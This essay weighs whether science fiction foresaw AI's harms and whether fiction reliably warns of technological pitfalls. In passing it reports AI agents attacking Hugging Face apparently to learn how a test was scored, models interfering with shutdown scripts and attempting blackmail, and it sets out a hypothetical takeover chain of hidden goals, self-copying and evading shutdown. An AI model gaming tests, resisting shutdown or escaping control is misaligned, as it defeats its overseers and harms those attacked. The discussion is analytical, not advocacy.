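Corrections to science fiction can also become outdated. In *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning*, Underwood (2021) argued that language models were much less like HAL than like Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", a story about a library with an endless supply of unread books. He wrote that a model had no desires or plans of its own and only moved among possible texts. He thought autonomous AI might be a few decades away and that people had more interesting things to worry about than a disobedient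 servant. His comparison still describes well how a model produces text, but five years later the attack on Hugging Face made the comparison to HAL relevant again.

### What SciFi-Benchmark measured

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) drew on 824 works, 95 of them scientific books. It reports that only 21.2 per cent of decisions by fictional AIs and robots matched human values, whereas a language model given written rules agreed with human judges 95.8 per cent of the time. The contrast suggests that real AI behaves much better than fictional AI, but the experiment covered far fewer than 824 works.

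The researchers began by asking a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. Without being given the books or scripts, the model then described each decision and its situation, and generated other things the machine could have done. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. Three people judged the answers to 51 of the questions, and the main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

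Those 51 questions came from six works: *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't fiction. The 21.2 per cent therefore describes a few dozen decisions at most, mainly from stories that people remember because a machine goes wrong. The model also got some plots wrong. In its version, Skynet attacks humanity to preserve the planet rather than itself. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the error, and add that writers' need to entertain may draw attention away from the duller problems of real robots.

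The two percentages also measure different things. The fictional machines were scored on their actions, while the real model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, only had to classify each answer on a list as breaking a rule or not. HAL might have passed that test, since a machine can identify murder as against the rules and still commit it. Likewise, a model that identifies blackmail as the wrong answer in a quiz may still attempt it when given an email account and a task to finish.

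According to the abstract, the 95.8 per cent score came from rules that a model had derived from science fiction. In the detailed results, it came from Asimov's three laws after a model had amended them. The original laws scored 91.0 per cent, as did the single instruction to do what is best for humanity. With no rules, Gemini scored 79.4 per cent on a vaguer question, whether each answer was desirable. When the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad, agreement under the amended laws fell to 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Under a generated set of 128 rules, more than 300,000 characters long, agreement was still 92.3 per cent after the same instruction.

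Sermanet and colleagues also conclude from Gemini's good sense that Bostrom's paperclip scenario is unlikely. In that scenario, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. They think an AI capable enough to do this would also understand that nobody wanted it. But the machine could know exactly what its makers meant and have no reason to care. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored, may have been closer to that case than to one of misunderstood instructions.

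### Five common errors and their exceptions

Critics often say that science fiction makes five mistakes about AI, showing it as the work of a lone inventor, confined to a single body, waking up suddenly, logical but bad with words, and malicious. Two further surveys help to test these criticisms. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) scores 115 fictional AIs from 1912 to 2019 between 0 and 1 on features such as language and physical form. The AIs were chosen with the help of Japanese critics and writers, and the selection favoured unusual machines over copies of earlier ones, so the sample probably understates how common the clichés are. *Untold AI* (2018), by the designer Christopher Noessel, compares the lessons that audiences might take from films and television with the recommendations in experts' manifestos.

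In some science fiction, a lone inventor creates a mind in private, as Nathan does in *Ex Machina* and Zoe Graystone does in *Caprica*. Today's leading models come from companies with large staffs, and they learn from the writing of millions of people. The lone inventor story suggests the wrong remedy. Someone could have prevented Ava by talking Nathan out of building her, but if one AI company stops, its competitors can carry on. Butler and Jones both understood this problem of competition, and the AIs in Chiang's and Hertling's stories are company products.

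The best-supported criticism is that science fiction gives too many AIs bodies. About 74 per cent of the AIs on screen are robots, according to *Untold AI*. Osawa and colleagues classed only 25 of the 115 AIs they chose as infrastructure, meaning AIs that run across a network, and all 25 date from 1970 or later. An early exception to the robots is Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), in which an AI made up of telephone networks recommends things to people. In the film *Her* (2013), a man is hurt to learn that the AI he loves is talking to thousands of other people at the same time. AIs that act in large groups are even less common, so the hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had few fictional predecessors.

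The tenth most common lesson on screen is that AI awakens suddenly. In *Electric Dreams* (1984), a home computer develops feelings after its owner spills champagne on it. Real models gained their abilities over several years, and researchers could measure the gains. Some models have interfered with shutdown scripts without any sign of an awakening. The best exception to the sudden awakening story is Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* (1995), in which a neural network learns language badly at first and improves through experiments and teaching. Yu gives it 8.4 out of 10 for creation, a higher score than he gives any of his top five.

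Most science fiction writers let their machines talk well, if only because a plot needs dialogue. Three of the four types that Osawa and colleagues identified, covering 97 of the 115 machines, average between 0.74 and 0.97 for language. But writers wrongly expected machines to master calculation first, and humour, tact and style last. Data in *Star Trek* calculates at enormous speed but struggles with jokes and small talk. Early language models, by contrast, wrote passable verse and got long multiplication wrong. Jonathan Swift came surprisingly close in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), where a professor has counted the proportions of nouns, verbs and particles in books and built a frame that shuffles words into sentences. The professor claims that it will let an ignorant person write philosophy and poetry.

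Malice is less common in science fiction than the critics suggest. Sermanet and colleagues had a model label the causes of bad decisions in 783 works. Misread orders were the most common cause, at 14.8 per cent, while self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and hatred wasn't in the top ten. The labels depend on the model's memory of the plots, so they are only a rough guide. Some fictional machines are malicious. The computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) tortures the last humans because it hates them, and Noessel found that machines that were evil from the start were especially common between 1965 and 1985.

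### Harms that fiction treated little or late

Science fiction seldom shows some of AI's harms, and Walton gives a good reason why. Writers usually make an AI into a character, but many of the harms don't resemble anything a person does. For example, a hiring program might wrongly reject one qualified applicant in fifty. Those applicants would never learn why, nobody would have intended it, and a hero would have no one to confront. Walton's list of such harms includes biased decisions, lost jobs, surveillance, disinformation, and AI's energy use and carbon emissions.

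Noessel found 22 of the experts' recommendations reflected on screen and 27 missing. Bias, privacy and autonomous weapons appeared. The missing recommendations include making AI reliable, making it explain its reasoning, letting people appeal its decisions, settling who is legally liable, and managing job losses. He suggests that the slow work of building and monitoring an AI makes poor cinema.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020. The scholars wanted more stories about ordinary chores, health care, the environment and social justice. The researchers recorded what the scholars believed was missing but didn't check it against the stories. Many of the supposed gaps have early exceptions.

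| Harm | Who found it neglected | Early exception |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | *Untold AI*; Walton | Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) |
| Legal liability | *Untold AI* | Asimov, "Galley Slave" (1957) |
| Decisions nobody can explain | *Untold AI*; Walton | Asimov, "Franchise" (1955) |
| Faked evidence | Walton | *The Running Man* (1987) |
| Unreliable answers | *Untold AI* | Asimov, "Reason" (1941), in part |
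| Energy and climate | Walton; Chubb and colleagues | No early example among those that Walton names |

"Galley Slave" covers two of these harms. A professor sues a robot manufacturer, claiming that its proofreading robot ruined his book. In fact, he ordered the changes himself because he feared that machines would take over scholarly work. In "Franchise", a computer decides an American election by questioning a single voter, who never learns how his answers settled it.

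Ideas that appeared early in fiction didn't always start there. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is about a society in which automation has left most people without useful work, but one of its characters credits the idea to Norbert Wiener. Murray Leinster has a stronger claim to being first with "A Logic Named Joe" (1946). In the story, every home has a screen connected to a shared store of information, and a faulty machine makes the whole system answer any question helpfully, including how to commit a murder without being caught. The authorities can't switch the system off because everyone depends on it. AI companies now work hard to stop chatbots from giving dangerous instructions.

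Most of these exceptions are in print, while Noessel surveyed film and television. Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read "Galley Slave", so a subject can be old in written science fiction and still be missing from the science fiction most people know.

Stories about AI's unreliability and environmental impact are harder to find. *Untold AI* observes that machines on screen nearly always work reliably. In "Reason", a robot becomes convinced that Earth doesn't exist and that it couldn't have been built by humans, but its delusion is consistent and it runs its space station perfectly. A chatbot is more likely to give nine correct answers and then invent the tenth in the same confident tone. AI's environmental impact has even less of a history in fiction. The closest of Walton's examples is Brian K. Hudson's "Virtually Cherokee" (2023), which links the fate of AI to that of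 mountains and rivers, but researchers were already measuring AI's energy use by then.

What counts as a gap also depends on who makes the list. In 2018, *Untold AI* classed legal personhood for AI as pure fiction because experts thought human-level AI was a long way off, but in 2022 Idaho passed a law against AI personhood.

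## Has fiction reliably flagged the pitfalls of technologies before they were visible?

AI may simply be a hard subject for novelists. Science fiction writers have also had more than a century to worry about bombs, computer networks, cloning and chemicals, and people now know what went wrong with many of these. Admirers of the genre usually point to its successes. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits the genre with "a formidable track record", including Arthur C. Clarke's tablet computer, Isaac Asimov's online education and Jules Verne's submarine.

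Most of these predict inventions, not harm. Verne's submarine was not much of a prediction, since the *H. L. Hunley* had sunk a warship in the American Civil War five years before his novel began to appear. A better standard, usually credited to the writer and editor Frederik Pohl, is that a good science fiction story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car.

### Wells, Leinster and Brunner

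H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes a world war in 1956 in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" by hand. In the novel, anyone can carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb in 1945, thirty-one years after the novel was published.

Wells dedicated the novel to Frederick Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) and acknowledged that it owed "long passages" to the eleventh chapter. Soddy was a chemist who had worked out with Ernest Rutherford that radium atoms break down spontaneously, and his book grew out of free public lectures in Glasgow. A reviewer in The Spectator (1909) highlighted the same facts that Wells would later use. Radium was expected to give out two million times as much energy as burning coal, and the reviewer compared the process to an explosive. The review that appears in Scientific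 American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) credits Wells with the bomb but calls it "inspired by" Soddy.

Soddy had warned of the weapon ten years before Wells did. In 1904 he told an audience of British military engineers that whoever learned to control this store of energy could destroy the earth with it.

Wells's own contribution was to imagine the weapon in use. Radium gives out its energy far too slowly to hurt an army, so he invented an element, Carolinum, that people could trigger to release energy faster. Carolinum loses half its power every seventeen days. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *The World Set Free*, the bombs have no more force than ordinary high explosive. They do their damage by continuing to explode. The Nuclear Museum illustrates this with Wells's image of a bomb crater like a small volcano. A real atomic bomb releases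 nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second, through a chain reaction that depends on neutrons, which nobody discovered until 1932.

H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914) was better on politics than on physics. Wells saw that cheap, portable atomic bombs would make war between great powers intolerable. But he expected the survivors to set up a world government almost at once, and cheap atomic energy to put millions of people out of work. In a later preface, he was pleased to have guessed the alliances and opening campaign of the First World War, which began within months of the novel's publication. He had set that war forty-two years too late, partly to give chemists time to develop atomic energy.

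Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), the story of the home network that will answer any question, does better on the first check. The network normally blocks dangerous questions, but a manufacturing accident lets one machine, Joe, bypass the blocks for everybody. People then ask how to rob banks and forge money, and a former girlfriend uses the system to track down the narrator, a repairman. Joe means no harm. The repairman says Joe only wants to be useful, unlike the ambitious robots in other stories, who want to replace humanity.

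The closest non-fiction was "As We May Think" (1945), published eight months earlier. In it, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, described a desk with screens that would store its owner's books and letters and link them together. Wells had campaigned in the 1930s for a shared world encyclopedia. Neither considered what might happen if such a system gave a good answer to a question it ought to refuse. Leinster did, and he traced the harm to a cause that an engineer could use, a machine that helps everyone who asks. But he underestimated how hard the remedy would be. His repairman unplugs the one faulty machine and puts it in his cellar, which wouldn't work against a program that anyone can copy.

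In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive called Nick Haflinger hides by rewriting his identity in a computer network that covers North America. He also writes "tapeworms", programs that spread through the network and that the government can't remove without shutting the network down. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled several thousand computers.

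Others had thought of self-spreading programs before Brunner. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on machines that copy themselves, and in 1971 Bob Thomas, an American engineer, wrote a program called Creeper that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. In fiction, David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) included a program called VIRUS. Brunner acknowledged a large debt to Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), a non-fiction bestseller, but Toffler's subject was the pace of change.

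Brunner also didn't treat the worm as a pitfall. Haflinger's last worm publishes the secrets of a corrupt government, and it does exactly what he wants. Morris's program caused chaos because it reinfected the same machines far more often than he intended. Brunner worried that officials would know everything about citizens who knew nothing about them, a fear that was reasonable in 1975 but already familiar. Programmers took the word "worm" from him. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox used it for their experimental programs, one of which they left running overnight. In the morning they found that it had crashed computers all over the building.

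### Misses and false alarms

Some of science fiction's failed predictions are merely funny. According to Big Issue, Asimov published a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest, seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so. Asimov told this anecdote to make fun of himself and said he had no gift for prophecy. In Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), a character in the twenty-first century has to visit a specialist library in London to look up a star's catalogue number.

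False alarms matter more here, because anyone using fiction as a warning system would have to act on them too. Harry Harrison's *Make Room! Make Room!* (1966) imagined 35 million hungry people in New York in 1999, when the real city had about 8 million. In Ira Levin's *The Boys from Brazil* (1976), a Nazi doctor clones Hitler 94 times. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person.

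A respected scientist's forecast was no better than Harrison's. Two years after Harrison's novel, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When that didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

Other warnings are hard to judge as right or wrong. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows babies in bottles and sorts them into castes. More than ten million children have been born through in vitro fertilisation since 1978, and no government has used it to create castes. But Huxley set the novel about six centuries ahead, so the castes could still come. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), nuclear war has killed everyone by 1963. The novel may have been a false alarm, or it may have helped frighten people into avoiding such a war, and nobody can tell which because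 the Cold War happened only once.

Testing whether fiction is reliable also requires starting from the harms and checking whether stories warned of them. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) collects case studies of hazards that governments were slow to act on. Factory inspectors in Britain reported the danger of asbestos dust in 1898. American public health experts objected to lead in petrol in the 1920s. Chemists worked out in 1974 that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. No well-known story seems to have warned of any of these before the specialists did. Like a hiring program's mistakes, these harms show up in statistics and give a novelist little material.

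### The nearest thing to a score

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of old predictions. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and critics had replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers did if they weren't selected for being famously right. Karnofsky searched for the "Big Three" of science fiction, a phrase he remembered, and took the names that came up: Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

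Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how the consultancy Arb Research gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Researchers searched these for predictions and worked with contractors to score them as right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned one based on the average for the author's dated predictions. The project took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they corrected.

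The table uses Karnofsky's counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead. It leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, as his percentages do. The figures for effects on the economy or culture come from subtracting the purely technical predictions from the total.

| Author | All predictions | Technology alone | Effects on the economy or culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
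| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Arb set out to exclude fiction, so the study measures how well three novelists predicted the future outside their stories. It can't show whether the stories were more or less accurate. A novelist might be more careful in an essay, or might think harder about consequences when a plot depends on them.

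The exclusion wasn't quite complete. Arb's spreadsheet for Clarke includes a prediction of "antideath hormone therapy", which Arb scored as wrong. The prediction comes from a sentence in a 1986 book about life in 2019. The sentence describes an invented person, Halley Archer, who starts the therapy in 2002 at the age of 92. It is hard to say whether Clarke expected the therapy or only needed a treatment for the character.

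The table also suggests a problem with using these writers as an early warning. All three predicted technology's capabilities better than its effects on the economy and culture, and many pitfalls are effects of that kind. Karnofsky treated the technical predictions as the most relevant and the cultural ones as the least, because he was mainly interested in forecasts of what AI will be able to do. For the question of pitfalls, that order should probably be reversed.

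A few of Clarke's entries are about AI. He wrote in 1986 that, since the military was paying for robots, people "should start worrying about a higher level of values". Arb scored this as right but called it "almost too vague to mean anything". It scored as wrong his claim that computers able to write programs would force thousands of programmers to retrain. That was fair for 2019, the year he was writing about, though programmers in 2026 might judge the claim less harshly.

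### Fine, or hopeless?

Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and concluded that people who make casual guesses about the distant future are not hopeless at it. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected cars to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust than these, because the people making them have spent thousands of hours on the evidence. Leech (2022) similarly says in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

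Karnofsky acknowledges that he had a stake in the answer, but he chose the three writers without looking for good or bad predictors. His method may still favour successful predictors, because readers decide over decades which writers count as great, and a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous might have dropped off the list. Asimov was also a well-known popular science writer, so his predictions weren't just a storyteller's guesses.

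The software engineer Dan Luu was much harsher. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself, and he marked their predictions as written, with no credit for coming close. The highest score among the futurists he could grade was 10 per cent. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer on AI, got 4 predictions right out of 59, or 7 per cent, although an admirer had put his accuracy at 86 per cent.

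Luu also thought that Arb had graded too leniently. One prediction graded as correct said only that something "may well" happen, and another was a series of questions. He objected to excluding near misses because he considered them wrong predictions. If every ambiguous case and near miss counts as a failure, Asimov's score falls from 44 to 35 per cent, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. This is stricter than Luu's approach, which would still exclude the ambiguous cases. He accepted that the three novelists scored well above the futurists he had assessed.

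He thinks the people who predicted well did so because they knew their subject in detail and criticised their own mistakes. His main examples were Microsoft executives writing about the internet in the 1990s. He chose them from memory because he already thought they had been right, and he admits that this biases the comparison. He also noticed that most of the futurists he assessed saw only the benefits of new technology, and that pessimists such as Ehrlich were no more accurate. A writer who always expects the worst will flag some real pitfalls even without any insight into the technology.

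Part of the disagreement is over what the predictions mean. In *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, the novelist John C. Wright calls Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 "both bold and accurate". He is answering a critic, Rye, who found the same predictions laughably inaccurate. One is that interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door, cash on delivery, and is "yours when you pay for it". Arb took this to mean commercial flights and marked it wrong. But Heinlein may have meant that the technology would be ready once somebody was willing to pay for it, which is at least arguable. Predictions in novels will be much harder to judge, since readers disagree even about a sentence in an essay.

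### Why a list of hits proves little

Suppose that 1,000 works of science fiction each make five claims about the future, and that each claim has a 1 per cent chance of coming true by luck. About 50 of the 5,000 claims would then come true, enough to fill a long and impressive article on successful predictions, even if none of the writers had any foresight.

The lucky hits will also be unevenly spread. About 951 of the works will have none, 48 will have one, and one will probably have two. The author of that last work will seem prescient, and readers will go back to the book to see what else is in it. Prolific writers also have an advantage, because someone who makes 500 claims can expect five hits by luck, while a better forecaster who wrote one novel may have none.

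Nobody knows whether 1 per cent is the right figure. The chance of a hit depends on how loosely the claims are worded. If a generous reader accepts rough resemblances and the chance rises to 5 per cent, the same 1,000 works yield 250 hits. Writers also copy one another, so the claims aren't independent. If 200 stories share a plot about machines that revolt, their claims will all come true or all fail together, and 200 such hits would be closer to one independent hit.

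The example doesn't show that writers have no foresight. If skill doubled their chances, the 5,000 claims would produce about 100 hits instead of 50. But 10,000 claims made without skill would also produce about 100 hits, so someone who sees only the list of hits can't tell whether the writers were skilled without knowing how many claims they made altogether.

### What a fair test would need

The researchers would have to choose the works before looking at their contents. They could draw several hundred at random from a catalogue of everything published between, say, 1930 and 1980, so that forgotten stories had the same chance of selection as famous ones. A reader replying to *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* similarly asks that studies of forecasters pick people "in some random-ish way" who aren't famous for their predictions.

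Readers would then record every warning in each work, along with its stated cause and harm. Ideally they wouldn't know which warnings came true, but adults already know about Hiroshima, and will therefore find more in Wells's writing about atomic bombs than in a novel about the dangers of television. The researchers could reduce this problem by hiding titles and dates, and by having different people extract the warnings and score them. They could avoid it by recording the warnings in this year's fiction and scoring them in thirty years.

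They would also need to treat non-fiction from the same years, such as science magazines, engineers' lectures and evidence to parliaments, in the same way. Without it, Wells would get credit for Soddy's warning. The comparison would also replace the invented 1 per cent with a real figure by showing how often non-fiction writers were right about the same technologies.

A fair test of fiction's foresight has to count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose novelists give 400 warnings, of which 20 come true, and scientists and journalists give 400, of which 40 come true. The novelists' 20 successes would look impressive on their own, but a government would have done better to read the scientists and journalists. A separate count should start from harms that are now well established and measure how many appeared in fiction first. Fiction that warned of nearly everything could do well on this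 second count and badly on the first.

The sample would have to be large. If it had only 100 works with five claims each, and each claim had a 1 per cent chance of being right by luck, guessing would produce about five hits. Writers skilled enough to double that rate would produce about ten. But guessing would produce ten or more hits about 3 per cent of the time, and the skilled writers would get fewer than ten nearly half the time, so the result would often be inconclusive.

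Nobody appears to have run a test like this on fiction. Arb's study comes closest, but it excludes the stories by design. The existing scores for AI stories come from people who knew the outcome when they chose what to look for. Karnofsky searched widely for systematic studies of futurists in general and found few.

Cost is one obstacle, and language models might lower it. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a model one of Asimov's newspaper articles and Arb's scoring rules. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of them the same score. Asimov stated those predictions fairly openly, and Spicer doesn't know whether the method would work where predictions are only implied, as they nearly always are in a story. Current models are also trained on text about what happened afterwards, so they would have at least as much hindsight as a human reader.

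## How much should a story change a forecast?

Nobody has measured how often novelists' warnings come true, so someone estimating the danger from AI has no hit rate to apply to a story. People bring stories into the discussion anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences, argued that people reason badly from such stories even when they don't believe them.

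### Treating a film as a precedent

Yudkowsky pointed out that people who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But when he asked people to suppose that someone built a very clever AI, they would reply that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He thought they were treating the film as history from another planet that might repeat itself here.

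Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a story as if it had happened. Someone had argued that Vernor Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to make people much cleverer, because the most advanced traveller in one of his novels didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character. He accepted that Vinge's choice might be evidence of what Vinge expected. But a novelist can have other reasons for weakening a character, such as needing him to have problems. At best, then, a story is evidence of its author's opinion, and a forecaster who wants Vinge's can read his 1993 essay instead.

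Yudkowsky also objected to starting a discussion with a film's plot. A forecaster could narrow down the possible futures by asking yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of those remaining. He suggested that a future as specific as *The Matrix* might take 100 such questions to pick out, and that anyone who starts by asking whether it will happen has skipped 98 of them. The numbers are illustrative, and the objection is much stronger against the whole plot of *The Matrix* than against a broader idea, such as machines resisting shutdown. Steve Omohundro reached that idea by reasoning about goals, not from a film.

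### Why a detailed plot seems likely

A scenario can seem more likely because it makes a satisfying story. LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* takes its term for this error from Bostrom (2002), who asked in *Existential Risks* when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and nobody to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off robot warriors, but it would be no fun to watch. The bias could also make people underestimate the risk of gradual disempowerment, since a company delegating a little more work to AI each year makes a dull story.

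Correcting for this bias would still leave the problem of detail. A forecaster can say that a weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a sword and a 20 per cent chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in which the narrator gives odds for everything, including which character is present, and it becomes unreadable after two paragraphs. Each detail a novelist chooses makes the whole story less likely to come true, though it often makes the story more convincing.

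In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment on this with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. (Both are geometric means, which keep a few high guesses from dominating.)

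The second figure should have been lower, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension. Judging a detailed chain of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Each forecaster in Istanbul gave only one of the two answers, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the error appears only when one compares the groups.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the invasion raised the estimates because it supplied a cause. They found the same pattern when they asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Fifty-eight per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake. The students seem to have judged how well the two facts fitted together, and much of a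 novelist's job is to make events fit together.

A story is more useful when it explains why a machine fails, because an engineer can see what to fix. A version of HAL's story with secret orders is more informative than one in which the computer simply turns bad. But the explanation also makes the story easier to believe, even though it makes the events less probable. A computer is less likely to kill its crew because of secret orders than to kill its crew for any reason at all.

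The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Take a plot with seven steps:

1. A company builds an AI more capable than its staff.
2. The AI has goals the company didn't intend.
3. Tests fail to reveal them.
4. The AI gains access to outside computers.
5. It copies itself.
6. People fail to shut down the copies.
7. The AI takes control of society.

Suppose a story reaches its ending through seven steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Of 100 possible futures, 70 contain the first step, 49 contain the first two, and 34 contain the first three. A reader who found every step likely could easily think the ending was likely too, but only about 8 of the 100 futures reach it by this route.

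Counting futures in this way also seems to protect people from the fallacy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65 per cent gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did. Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* how the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues fiercely criticised Kahneman and Tversky's wider work on biases. But Gigerenzer has long argued that people reason better about frequencies than about probabilities, so readers on either side of the dispute could use this method.

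The calculation can also mislead in the other direction. The chance of each step depends on which steps have already happened. If the first three each have a 70 per cent chance, but the remaining four might each have a 90 per cent chance once those have occurred, the total would be about 22.5 per cent. The 8 per cent also applies only to this plot, and people could lose control of AI in other ways. Four alternative plots with a 5 per cent chance each would bring the total to 28 per cent, if no two of the five could happen together. A far-fetched film plot is therefore a poor reason to reject the danger in general.

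### What the existence of revolt stories shows

Another argument is that so many writers have imagined machines revolting that there must be some real danger. We can test this by asking how likely people would be to write such stories if there were no danger.

Writers would probably produce stories about machine revolts even if machines posed no danger. Revolts make good plots, and Čapek had real workers and slaves to draw on. Suppose the chance that writers would produce such stories is 95 per cent if the danger is real and 90 per cent if it is not, and that a forecaster initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. In 1,000 possible worlds, the danger is real in 100, and 95 of these have revolt stories. Of the 900 worlds without the danger, 810 have them too. Our world has revolt stories, so it is one of these 905 worlds. The danger is real in 95 of them, or about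 10.5 per cent, so the forecaster should raise the estimate by about half a percentage point.

Repeating this for every story would be a mistake, because writers copy one another and so their stories aren't independent evidence. Someone who treated 100 revolt stories as independent, each as strong as the first, would raise a forecast from 10 per cent to 96.

A more unusual story could be stronger evidence. If writers were twice as likely to invent a particular mechanism in a world where it was a real danger, finding it in a story would raise a forecaster's estimate that the danger is real from 10 per cent to about 18. But nobody knows how to measure that ratio, and a forecaster who understands the mechanism can usually examine it directly. For example, someone who has worked through Omohundro's reasons why a machine might resist being switched off learns almost nothing more about real machines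 from HAL's doing so.

The same arithmetic applies to people who dismiss a danger because it resembles a film. Sandra Wachter's suspicion of "Terminator scenarios" is useful if it leads people to ask where a warning came from. But if a man fears AI only because he has seen *The Terminator*, his fear gives his friends no evidence either way about the danger. For the resemblance alone to cut an estimate from 10 per cent to 2, revolt stories would have to be more than five times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, and there is no obvious reason they would be. Readers in 1914 could have dismissed atomic bombs because they appeared in a Wells novel, but that would not have made Soddy's physics any less sound.

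### Where a story can help

The Istanbul experiment can also be read as an argument for stories. The forecasters who considered only a suspension of relations may have estimated too low a probability because they hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland. If someone had then mentioned one, they would have been right to raise their estimate of a suspension from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge its probability.

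Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, makes a similar distinction in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He considers science fiction "not predictive, but exploratory" and admits to "a zillion misses". His centre commissions stories and asks experts to respond to them. Responding to a story by the novelist Paolo Bacigalupi, the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that it had revealed a connection in robotics law "that had never before occurred to me". Calo could learn from the story without thinking its events likely, because it gave him a new question that he could answer from the law.

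Stories can also expose an assumption that experts don't know they are making. Finn helped run a workshop for nuclear policy specialists, who found it almost impossible to imagine a world without nuclear weapons. Several couldn't see any plausible path to one. They may have been right, but a group that has never pictured an outcome can't have compared it carefully with the alternatives. The organisers later commissioned writers and artists to imagine such a world.

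Finn also argues that writing about people forces an author to settle practical questions, such as who owns a new machine, who pays for it, who repairs it and what happens when someone drops food into it. Working through these details can reveal consequences that an engineer's proposal leaves vague. The same details make a story improbable, because the exact owner and accident it describes almost certainly won't occur, but someone will still have to be responsible for repairs.

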